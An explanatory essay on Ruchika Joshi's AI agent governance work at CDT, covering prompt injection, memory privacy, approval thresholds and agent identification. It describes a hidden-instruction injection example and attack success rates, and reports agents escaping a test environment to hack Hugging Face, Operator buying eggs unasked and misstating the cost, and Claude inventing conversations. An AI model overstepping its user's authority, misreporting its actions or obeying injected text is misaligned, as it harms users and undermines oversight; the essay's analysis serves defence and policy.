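# Ruchika Joshi on governing AI agents at the Center for Democracy and Technology

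## Joshi's career and the meaning of "AI agent"

Ruchika Joshi researches AI governance, the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. She writes mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users where earlier products would have given advice. Her fullest statement on them is *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, an article Tech Policy Press published in April 2025. In May 2025 she and Chinmay Deshpande published a brief, "AI Agents In Focus", and in January 2026 she and Miranda Bogen wrote about AI systems' memory of their users.

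Joshi did this work at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington whose staff also cover privacy, surveillance, free expression and elections. Its AI Governance Lab, where Joshi is a fellow and Bogen is director, opened in 2023. According to CDT (2025), the Lab advises developers on protecting users' rights and examines how companies specify, train and test their models.

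### From public services to AI policy

Joshi came to AI from public services. She managed technical programmes in health, education and employment, with teams that advised governments, businesses and international bodies across Asia and Africa. She describes one project from those years in *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology*, a 2025 interview with Siegel Family Endowment, whose fellowship she held. The project aimed to use machine learning to help governments allocate public services to 250 million people living in poverty. Joshi does not say how many people it reached.

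Joshi learned from this period that "better technology doesn't automatically lead to better outcomes", especially for vulnerable groups. Someone has to do the work between a technical advance and the person it should help. When the interviewer asks what other researchers should study, she names this same gap. Her examples are how to apply a measure of fairness where demographic data is incomplete or politically sensitive, and what oversight a public office with little money can sustain. She gives no case of a good tool that failed, so the lesson is a practitioner's observation. It helps explain why, in her later writing on agents, she focuses less on how capable the models are than on who decides when an agent must stop and ask.

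After the programme work, Joshi served as chief of staff to two chief executives, one at a global development consultancy and the other at a start-up that automates survey research. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Ruchika Joshi*, a profile for the 2024–2025 fellowship cohort, she took a master's degree at the Harvard Kennedy School, where her research covered accountability for AI safety and human oversight of AI systems. The profile also lists, without years, her work on AI governance and online safety before CDT with Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the UK Parliament's science and technology committee, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In a May 2025 staff profile, Joshi said she had worked in data, technology and society for about eight years, focusing closely on AI safety and governance for the last three.

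She was still at CDT that autumn, when CDT (2025) announced her as a speaker at a November event on data ethics in AI governance. A CDT staff page lists her as AI Governance Fellow, but its only date is a 2026 copyright line, so her position in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

### Where a chatbot ends and an agent begins

Joshi follows common usage in defining an AI agent as an AI system designed to plan and carry out tasks for a user with increasing autonomy, though she warns that the definition's boundaries are not sharp. A chatbot generates a response and a recommendation engine (the software that proposes the next film or product) makes a suggestion, but both leave a person to make the decision and carry it out. An agent carries out the decision, usually by working directly with outside websites or tools through APIs, which let one program send requests to another.

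So an AI agent differs from a chatbot in that it can carry out actions, and that is a sensible place for a policy writer to draw the line. If a chatbot recommends the wrong medicine, the patient still has a chance to notice before buying it, but once an agent orders it, the mistake has been acted on and the order charged.

The definition is weaker as a test for sorting products, because "increasing autonomy" sets no threshold. Some broad definitions count a chatbot that searches the web before it answers as an agent because it uses a tool. On Joshi's account it is at most a borderline case, since the user still makes and carries out the choice. An October 2024 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no consensus definition and avoided the sorting problem by treating agency as a matter of degree. It used four marks: more complex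 goals, more complex environments, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action. On that scale, a system that breaks into a network by itself is more agentic than a chatbot that coaches a human hacker.

Marketing adds to the confusion over what "agent" means. In MIT's *What is agentic AI today*, a computer scientist at the university calls the word "just a brand name", though the interview describes agentic AI much as Joshi does, as AI that takes actions. The consultancy Gartner reviewed thousands of products sold as agents and judged about 130 of them genuine, according to materialtech's business newsletter *all eyes on agents*. A law that applied to every product sold as an agent would therefore cover many ordinary chatbots and miss any real agents sold under other names.

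### Booking a flight, step by step

Joshi gives the example of buying a plane ticket. A chatbot might have suggested routes, but developers now design agents to find the cheapest flight, book it, fill in the user's passport information and email the boarding pass. She does not explain how agents are built, but CSET and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, describe much the same design. An agent is built around a foundation model, the large general-purpose model that also powers chatbots. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, connects the model to stored information and to tools such as a browser.

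The model by itself only produces output, mostly text. It cannot open a web page, for example, but it can request an action in a fixed format. The scaffolding reads the request, runs the right tool, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is done or the scaffolding stops it.

To search for a fare, the user types a destination and a date. The model breaks the job into parts and writes a search request, the scaffolding passes the request to a flight-search service, and the service returns a list of prices for the model to compare. The system may also use memory, which is information about the user kept from earlier sessions, such as a home airport or a dislike of dawn departures. A chatbot with web search could do everything the agent has done so far, and a mistake at this stage only gives the user a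 poor suggestion.

Booking is different because it involves a payment. The model now outputs a request to buy, and the tool is the airline's payment page. The scaffolding is the natural place for a check, because a developer can program it to hold the purchase until the user confirms, whatever the model outputs.

To fill in the passport form, the system needs the user's full name, passport number and expiry date, which it gets from memory or a connected account. The model matches each item to a field, and the browser tool types it in. If two digits were swapped, the user would not notice until the airport. The model also reads a page written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in such material.

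Emailing the boarding pass requires access to the user's mailbox. The model picks the address and writes the message, and the mail tool sends it. If the address is wrong, the boarding pass could go to a stranger.

Each step relies on the result of the previous one, so errors add up. If the errors are independent, an agent that gets each of the four steps right 95% of the time will complete the whole errand about 81% of the time.

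### The brief and the six questions

In "AI Agents In Focus", a May 2025 brief, Deshpande and Joshi tried to give this discussion a common vocabulary. This description relies on CDT's summary in its 30 May newsletter, *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025). CDT writes that people often lack precise language for what agents are, let alone to "debate and explore important policy responses". The brief covers the kinds of agentic products companies are building, how agents work, and six policy considerations: security, privacy, control, human-likeness, governance infrastructure and the allocation of responsibility. The newsletter does not name the products or explain the workings, but Joshi's April article gives examples of agents demonstrated around that time, which shop for groceries on a computer, automate approvals in a personnel department, and manage legal compliance tasks.

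The six considerations match the six questions that Joshi had asked developers a month earlier. She asked how they keep agents from being hacked or used for hacking, how much agents know about users and who they may share it with, and what control users have over what agents do. She also asked what shared technical or legal infrastructure governing agents requires, how to limit the risks of human-like design, and what responsibilities developers bear when agents cause harm.

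Joshi presents these as open questions because, in her view, the companies had not answered them publicly. She grants that OpenAI and Anthropic published some details of capabilities and safety testing, but finds their assurances about reducing risk vague and short on evidence. Other companies published late or not at all. Independent research supports her view. *The AI Agent Index* found in February 2025 that developers generally gave ample information about what their systems could do but limited information about safety and risk management. A later edition, the *2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used systems in detail and still started from the premise that there were no clear answers about how companies evaluate agents or what guardrails they use.

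### Do agents still break easily?

In April 2025 Joshi wrote that agents had been "quick to break". She explained that they run on the same foundation models as other AI products and inherit the same bias, invented facts, brittle reasoning and poor understanding of the real world. In the Siegel interview she concluded that agents were unreliable in high-stakes fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and financial services.

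This was a fair reading at the time. The materialtech newsletter cites a Salesforce researcher's finding that agents completed 58% of single-step tasks in customer-management software and 35% of tasks with several steps. It also describes a trial in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop. Claude lost money, gave in to customers who manipulated it, and made up conversations.

The best test of whether the premise has lasted comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run models on the same tasks, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself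 runs.

In March 2025, a month before Joshi's article, the best models had a time horizon, the length of task they could complete, of about an hour. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes progress on skills relevant to AI research as rapid and increasingly hard to measure. METR's original chart had shown the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and finds some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

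It's hard to reconcile those numbers with "quick to break" as a general description. But a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and someone booking a flight cares about the failure rate on short errands. If we assume, as a rough simplification, that the risk of failure is spread evenly over a task, a model with a one-hour horizon would fail at about 11 in 100 jobs that take a person ten minutes, and a model with Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fail at about 2 in 100. That is a large improvement, but at that rate, a million bookings would still leave more than 20,000 people with the wrong ticket or none.

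The tasks are also mostly software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that enthusiasts read METR's chart as a forecast for knowledge work in general, which it does not measure. METR's newer results partly support this objection. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When an agent books a flight, software can check that the ticket exists, but it takes judgment to decide whether a traveller with a tight connection and a small child would have wanted it.

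The part of Joshi's case about plain mistakes rests on the premise. These mistakes include using the wrong form, misreading a price, and making a purchase that nobody asked for. Better models make them rarer, but a user who has watched fifty bookings go through correctly will probably not check the next one.

Most of the other concerns grow as agents improve. People give more accounts and personal data to an assistant that works, so a leak or a successful prompt injection exposes more. More capable agents are also more useful to criminals. Agents that complete their tasks will send more traffic to websites that cannot tell them from people, and people trust a fluent, competent agent more easily than a clumsy one. Liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, needs to be settled unless agents never fail.

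The 2025 premise has held up worst in cybersecurity. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed something similar about its own models. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), rejects the label "rogue" for these cases because the agents were doing what their operators had asked, which was to "accomplish some goal by any means necessary". Joshi had worried about agents too unreliable for security work, but these agents did damage because they were good at it.

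## Security and personal data

Joshi's first question to developers was about hacking. She argues that a successful prompt injection is more serious against an agent, because an agent reads material from strangers, holds its user's data and can take actions. The weakness existed before agents did. A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which words are instructions to follow and which are only material to read. Database engineers solved a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into web forms, by making their software handle commands and data separately, but a language model by itself has no such separation.

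Suppose a page of hotel reviews contains a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to forward the user's ten latest emails to a certain address. A chatbot with no access to the mailbox might produce a strange summary, but an agent that books hotels and also handles the user's mail could send the emails. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes a similar flaw in Microsoft's widely used 365 Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak, through which hidden instructions could extract data without the user doing anything.

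### Reading the 88% figure

Joshi gives the example of Anthropic, which reported blocking 88% of prompt injection attempts in tests of Computer Use, its experimental agent for operating a computer. Joshi asks which kinds of attack the developer reliably blocks, how the defences will change as attackers adapt, whether anyone can compare one company's rate with another's, and whether a 12% failure rate is acceptable in finance, healthcare or cybersecurity.

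The remaining 12% matters more than it seems to because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰). This calculation is an illustration, not Joshi's own, and real attempts are not independent.

In a February 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%. VentureBeat took these figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt. Some test scenarios were probably easy to break while others resisted nearly every attack, so repeated attempts helped the attacker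 less than that calculation predicts. Safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. This partly answers Joshi's question about which attacks a developer can block. It also means that a buyer can learn very little from one percentage for a whole model, because so much depends on where the agent is working.

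Later models do much better. According to The Decoder, no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but a system with a true failure rate of 2% in such scenarios would still pass all 129 about 7% of the time.

Cross reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 figures, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections, which arrive in the conversation, but 97.13% against indirect ones, which sit in outside material that the model reads. Browsing agents constantly face the indirect kind, and an attacker can target many of them with one page. If a thousand agents read a poisoned page that works as well as the average attack in OpenAI's test, about 29 on average will follow its instructions, whether or not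 the attempts are independent.

A buyer can't use these results to rank the two companies, because they ran different tests and counted attempts differently. Gray Swan's test comes closer to what Joshi asked for, because an outside firm can run the same attacks against any developer's model.

Outside testers also continued to bypass AI systems' defences in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that in June the security firm LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, into bypassing their guardrails. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that uses office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

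In August 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Attack rates have fallen a long way since then, and the 88% figure no longer describes the best agents. But a low average rate does not guarantee security, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

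The acceptable failure rate depends on what a hijacked agent can do. One failure in thirty could do little harm if the agent can only read public pages, but much more if it has access to a pension account. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* therefore recommends that ordinary application code check every tool request against what the user is authorised to do. This check works even when an attacker has fooled the model.

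A rule written into the model's instructions is weaker. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report on leaked instructions for Claude Fable 5.2, describes an order to refuse to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords, even when the user has authorised it. This would prevent some of the worst outcomes as long as the model follows the order, but prompt injection can cause a model to disregard its instructions.

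### Users who misuse their own agents

Joshi also raises the risk that users will deliberately misuse their own agents, especially for hacking. Defences against injection are little help because the harmful instruction comes from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey and who will approve each step. Developers rely partly on training models to refuse such requests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models.

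Refusing harmful requests offers limited protection. A tester hired to probe a company's network makes many of the same requests as a criminal, and a patient criminal can divide a job into steps that each look harmless.

### What a scheduling agent can work out

An agent can expose personal data without any attacker. Joshi gives the example of a scheduling agent that connects to a user's email, calendar and messaging apps. It may see event details and login credentials, which the user might expect. It may also infer things the user never wrote down, such as a medical condition or financial activity. For instance, it might guess that the user has a kidney condition from a recurring hospital appointment in the calendar and an email confirming a parking space near the hospital's kidney unit.

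Joshi thinks agents could collect more personal data than earlier products did. A social media platform or traditional app may store data for a defined set of functions, while developers intend agents to work across platforms and tasks over long periods. Each new connection makes the agent more helpful, so developers have a reason to ask for it.

Joshi acknowledges that users have some control. In April 2025 OpenAI already offered one-click deletion of browsing data, chats and login sessions. She is concerned about people who never use these options, and asks what the agent keeps about them between sessions, whether the developer can use it to infer their political views or mental health, and what the agent passes to other services. Deletion also works best on things people can see. Someone can delete an email about the kidney unit, but is unlikely to look for a conclusion they don't know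 the system has drawn.

### The case against one big memory

Joshi returned to these questions in January 2026 in *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier*, an MIT Technology Review article written with Miranda Bogen. They begin by accepting that memory has potential advantages. Agents that book travel or file taxes rely on storing and retrieving increasingly intimate details.

Few people dispute that premise. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, also say that an agent's usefulness depends on its ability to collect and act on memories of its user. But the premise is easy to overstate. An AI travel agent needs a passport number on the day it books a flight, and it could ask for the number each time. Storing the number saves the user some typing. How much memory an agent needs varies by task, and an agent that works better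 with memory does not necessarily need everything it could store.

The second premise concerns how agents store information about their users. Someone might ask one agent to draft an email to a boss, give medical advice, budget for holiday gifts and help with a quarrel. Joshi and Bogen write that most agents put all of this information into a single unstructured repository, even though different contexts, purposes or permissions may once have kept it apart. When an agent connects to outside apps or other agents, the information can also end up in shared pools. Joshi and Bogen point to some early exceptions. Claude keeps separate memories for different projects, and OpenAI says it keeps conversations in ChatGPT Health apart from other chats.

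They then argue that pooled information will cross from one context into another. A chat about food preferences for a grocery list could affect which health insurance options the user later sees, and a search for restaurants with accessible entrances could affect a salary negotiation. Both examples are hypothetical and depend on some intermediate steps. In the restaurant case, the system would have to store the search as a fact about the user, perhaps as a need for step-free access. When the user asks for help with a letter about pay months later, the system would retrieve that fact, and the model might mention the access need or suggest asking for less without mentioning it. If the agent is negotiating with the employer's own software, it could also pass the fact to that software.

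The grocery case also depends on an inference. A Project Liberty newsletter gives an example in which an AI system concludes from a user's search for gluten-free restaurants that the user has coeliac disease. That conclusion might be wrong, since the user may have been booking dinner for a friend.

The evidence that information crosses contexts is stronger than the evidence that this does serious harm. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Grant Blashki (2026), a doctor in Melbourne, recounts asking an AI assistant about a child's rash while at the clinic. The assistant answered, then asked whether the child was a patient or a grandchild. Nobody lost money or a job, but a fact about Blashki's family had surfaced unexpectedly in a clinical exchange. The insurance and salary cases remain predictions, but they are plausible because the same retrieval step would produce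 them.

Pooling also makes the security problem worse. If an injected instruction tells an agent to reveal stored information, the damage depends on how much the agent can retrieve at that moment, which could be nearly everything if there is a single store.

### Separating memories and limiting their use

Joshi and Bogen want memory systems to distinguish specific memories, related memories and categories of memory. A specific memory might be that a user buys gluten-free bread. Related memories would connect that purchase to a diagnosis of coeliac disease. A category such as health or work would group memories so that one rule could cover them. A system that cannot make these distinctions has to treat the purchase and the diagnosis alike.

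They also want each memory to include a record of where it came from, when, and in what context. Developers could then limit how particular kinds of memory are used, with stricter rules for sensitive subjects such as medical conditions.

In the salary example, the access need would be stored in the health category, with a note that it came from a restaurant search. When the user asked for help with the letter about pay, the software would request only work memories, so the model would never receive the access need and could not reveal it, even to an attacker who had taken control of the model. If the system instead gave the model every memory and told it to ignore the medical ones, the limit would depend on the model following that instruction.

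Provenance could also help software reject false memories planted by attackers. Suppose a malicious web page gets an agent to store a new bank account number for paying the user's landlord. A record showing that the number came from a web page, not the user, would give the software grounds to reject it.

For these reasons, Joshi and Bogen advise using structured databases before storing memories in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can label, filter or delete a database entry, but a fact spread across the weights is much harder to find, restrict or remove. Joshi and Bogen accept that memories in the weights might produce better personalisation, and they prefer databases only until researchers can make those memories governable.

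There are three remaining proposals. Users should be able to see, edit and delete what a system remembers about them. Developers should set strong defaults, because few people will manage hundreds of stored facts one by one. Independent researchers should test systems with memory switched on, under realistic conditions, because developers have a financial interest in showing that people want personalised products. Bogen expands on these incentives in a guest essay whose title compares personalised AI to "the worst part of social media's playbook".

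### Where the remedies run into trouble

Users often want an agent to use their information from one context in another. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a hypothetical agent that renews a driving licence. It may have to fill in the application, book a test, and apply for a disability placard or a fee waiver, using a calendar, medical records and bank statements together. Strictly separating health, financial and travel information would make the agent useless for that errand. Someone with a severe allergy would likewise want an agent to take account of it when handling groceries, restaurants and flights. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues more generally that personalisation benefits consumers.

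Joshi and Bogen's scheme can accommodate this, because it limits uses and does not ban all sharing between categories. The user could open the medical records only for the licence application. But if the user must decide every time whether to open them, the agent becomes less convenient. If the agent decides, the protection depends on its judgment, and if the developer sets a general rule, it will suit some people badly. Closing off sensitive categories by default seems right for the insurance case, where the user gains nothing from the disclosure, but less obviously right for the allergy.

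Provenance records add a privacy risk because they are themselves personal data. "Allergic to penicillin, from a chat at 2 a.m. on 3 March about a hospital admission" reveals much more than "Allergic to penicillin" alone. If a user deletes the memory, its provenance record should presumably be deleted too, but an auditor may need some trace to confirm the deletion. Developers could reduce this problem, though not eliminate it, by keeping the trace brief and storing it apart from the content.

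Inference is the hardest problem for the separation proposal. If a user deletes a diagnosis of coeliac disease but two years of shopping lists stay in memory, the model could infer the diagnosis again the next day. Memories in one category can also reveal information that belongs in another. Work memories that show someone leaving early every Tuesday and avoiding travel may point to medical treatment, even if they contain no health records. According to an article on AI inference in Tech Policy Press, the deeper problem is that companies can collect ordinary interactions to build the ability to infer things, then use that ability far from the context in which people shared the information.

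Provenance can help a little by linking a stored conclusion to the entries behind it, so that the system deletes them together. But the system can still draw a new inference from the entries that remain. Limits on use work better, because a rule against using health information in a pay negotiation can cover an inferred illness as well as a recorded one. These limits probably matter more than how the system organizes stored information, but they are harder to check from outside, so independent testing is an important part of the proposal. A tester could plant a fact in one context, ask for help in another, and count how often the fact appears or changes the answer.

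In a blog post, Schneier argues that personal data stores should be separate from AI systems altogether, because building a good model and protecting data take different kinds of expertise. Schneier discloses working on such a system at a company called Inrupt. Separate stores would stop one AI company from holding all of a user's personal data by default, but Joshi and Bogen's limits on use would still be necessary to govern what an agent may do with data the user has released for a task.

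### What memory products offered in 2026

Around the time of Joshi and Bogen's article, companies were expanding what their AI systems could remember. According to ITIF's May 2026 market survey, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in 2025 to draw on past conversations and preferences. Google's Personal Intelligence, which prompted the article, connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Microsoft had announced that Copilot would retain users' preferences, workflows and earlier interactions.

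By November, according to 凤凰网, Claude could also import a user's memories from other AI systems with one click. This makes it easier to leave a company whose privacy practices the user dislikes. But it could also transfer years of mixed memories at once, and unless the import includes the source of each memory, the new system will have no way to distinguish a diagnosis from a guess.

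## User control, agent identification and human-like design

Joshi also asks developers how much control users have over what an agent does. An agent that rarely checks with its user may do things the user never wanted. But Joshi accepts that having to approve or watch every step erodes the main reason to use an agent, since the user might as well do the job themselves.

Too little oversight is more dangerous when agents act quickly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warns that without a person in the loop, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession. It may have finished the sixth step before anyone notices a mistake in the second.

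Developers manage this trade-off with an approval threshold, a rule for which of an agent's actions need the user's approval first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can therefore require even an excellent booking agent to ask before it pays. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* adds that it matters whether the developer, the user, or the deployer (the business that puts the agent to use) makes this choice. A shop that deploys a shopping agent, for instance, would gain from fewer approval requests before checkout.

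### The $31 eggs

Joshi's main example is Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. In her account, a user asked it to locate a nearby grocery store with the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31. The request is slightly different in the original report, The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ..." and gave it an address and access to grocery delivery accounts with saved credit cards.

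Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said Operator could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved to Instacart instead. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later a credit card app sent an alert about a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68.

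Fowler had only asked Operator to find eggs, but his wording makes the mistake a little easier to understand. A request about delivery, followed by an address and a login, looks more like the start of an order than a question about nearby shops would.

OpenAI set the approval threshold in the right place. The *Operator System Card* (2025), published about two weeks before the purchase, explains that the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Its policy required confirmation before a purchase or an email and ruled out stock trades altogether, so the grocery order clearly needed approval. The login was a weaker point, because Fowler also gave Operator the use of the saved cards by letting it search for prices.

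Enforcement failed. OpenAI had trained the model to ask for confirmation, so this safeguard depended on the same model whose mistakes it was meant to catch. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements.

A missed confirmation does harm only if the action is also wrong. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes. Five were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person. The company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the reduction is the same for these more serious mistakes, about five would remain in every 1,000 tasks, a rate that may be tolerable when ordering groceries but is high for filling in medical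 forms.

Ordinary software could enforce the rule more firmly by holding every payment until the user clicks to approve it, whatever the model outputs. This is harder on the open web than in a developer's own shop, because the software has to identify which button on an unfamiliar page completes a purchase.

Operator's report disclosed the purchase but understated the cost by $11.75, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees, according to The Washington Post. That suggests a misreading rather than an attempt to deceive. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator missed a minus sign and presented an internet plan that cost $13 a month less as one that cost $13 a month.

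Inaccurate reports from an agent also make a user's approval less meaningful. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve a $19.68 order, any approval would have been based on a false price. Joshi therefore asks how developers ensure that agents accurately report what they plan to do, what they have done, and why. In this case, Fowler first learned of the purchase from the credit card app, which did not depend on Operator.

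By 2026, companies were building other independent records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party to a disputed transaction received, but it does not help when an agent buys something its user never approved, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank, too, may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Fowler's bank, for example, would have seen a valid card and an ordinary grocery order.

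The worry had also reached personal finance journalism by November 2026, when Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* advised readers on "rogue AI buys", though such advice doesn't show how often they happen. ChatGPT's later agent mode also asks permission before buying anything, according to AARP, and OpenAI acknowledges that risks remain.

### When approvals cost more than they protect

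*Agentic Commerce Needs Better Fraud Controls, Not More Friction*, a November 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues against requiring more approvals. Businesses already let employees buy supplies and book travel within set limits. Requiring an owner to confirm every order an agent places would bring back the paperwork the agent was meant to remove.

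The Center also doubts that approvals would stop much fraud. Suppose an agent reorders office supplies from approved vendors, and a criminal takes over one vendor's account. The agent orders an approved product and stays within its spending limit. An owner asked to approve the order would see nothing unusual and would probably say yes.

The Center still accepts that an agent might need confirmation to buy from an unfamiliar supplier or to exceed its spending limit. It wants standards that let users specify what an agent can buy, from whom, for how much, and when it must ask. Since Joshi also thinks too many approvals defeat the purpose, the two positions are closer than the article's title suggests.

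Joshi's examples show why spending limits are not enough. Operator did not have permission to buy anything, but a $50 grocery limit would still have let the egg order through. She also worries about agents filling in the wrong medical form or sending a sensitive email too early. Neither action involves spending money, so the threshold has to depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo.

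Joshi asks developers how they set their thresholds for user approval but does not propose one, so her position is less help in deciding how many approval requests are too many. Someone who gets twenty requests a day may start approving them all out of habit, even an important one. To choose a threshold well, developers would need to know how often users reject an action when asked, and how often rejecting it prevents a real loss.

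Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a group of banks warned shopping agents risk outpacing consumer protections and industry standards. Banks have a financial interest in this issue, since they often bear the cost of card fraud.

### How websites can recognise an agent

Approvals protect the person using an agent, but websites and other people may also need to know that an agent is acting. In April 2025 Joshi wrote that there was no standard way to distinguish AI-generated from human traffic. This made it hard to track or audit what agents did, even when they overwhelmed websites or helped people commit large-scale fraud.

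No single developer can solve the problem of agent identification, because a label is useful only if websites can read it and other developers also use it. If only one company labelled its agents, it could lose business, because websites might block them and let competitors' unlabelled agents through. Joshi notes that OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a shared way of connecting models to outside tools. But a shared protocol does not determine which agents must identify themselves or who enforces the rule.

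Identifying agents can also conflict with privacy, anonymity and free expression. Suppose someone uses an agent to research a medical clinic and post anonymous criticism of a local official. If the agent's identifier included the user's name, websites could link the two activities. An identifier that named only the company running the agent would reveal less, but anyone investigating fraud would depend on that company's records. Even people who don't use agents could lose some anonymity if websites began asking every unlabelled visitor to prove they were human.

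Many identification schemes use digital signatures. The company running an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding the secret key and that nobody has altered the signed parts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which the Center for Data Innovation cites as an example, uses signatures to help merchants authenticate shopping agents.

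Loosemore (2026) reports in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that some agents running on companies' servers were signing their traffic by August 2026. But a signature does not show what the user has allowed, and a hijacked agent may still have a valid one. Loosemore therefore advises services to check that the user's permission covers the exact action and is still valid, and then to apply their own limits. For example, a council might let a signed agent renew a parking permit but ask the resident to confirm a change of bank details.

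An agent working in the user's own browser may not identify itself as an agent. It uses the same login, cookies and device as the user, so it may look like an ordinary customer to a website. Software that looks for automated behaviour may catch some of them, but it can't reliably tell whether the user authorised the agents' actions.

Loosemore proposes protecting important actions with spending caps, fresh confirmations, receipts and ways to undo a mistake, whether or not an agent has identified itself. This also avoids making everyone prove they are human. The confirmation should reach the user by a separate route, such as a phone, because an agent in the browser could click a confirmation button itself.

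Work on shared standards had begun by then. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) describes a new agent standards initiative from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops voluntary standards with industry. *Governing AI Agents* recommends setting identification and attribution standards through an open process, and Partnership on AI put infrastructure for governing agents, with privacy safeguards, first among its priorities for 2026. These efforts support Joshi's view that the problem needs collective action, but developers can ignore voluntary standards.

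A US appeals court held that the person who directs an agent to access a password-protected website is responsible for that access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). The ruling has made it more important to know whom an agent is acting for, which an identifier that names only the developer would not show.

### Agents that seem human

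Users can also lose control because they trust an agent too much. They might, for example, approve a purchase without reading the details. Joshi argues that as AI systems imitate people and carry out tasks for users, those users may trust the systems more, disclose more sensitive information and become emotionally attached. Joshi worries that this leaves people open to emotional manipulation, impersonation scams and unhealthy relationships, especially if they are young, isolated or emotionally vulnerable.

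Joshi asks what developers do to encourage or prevent attachment, and whether users can adjust how human an agent seems. She also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI is enough, since people tend to attribute human qualities to these systems anyway.

As evidence, Joshi cites research by OpenAI and MIT that appeared in two linked papers. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a randomised trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished.

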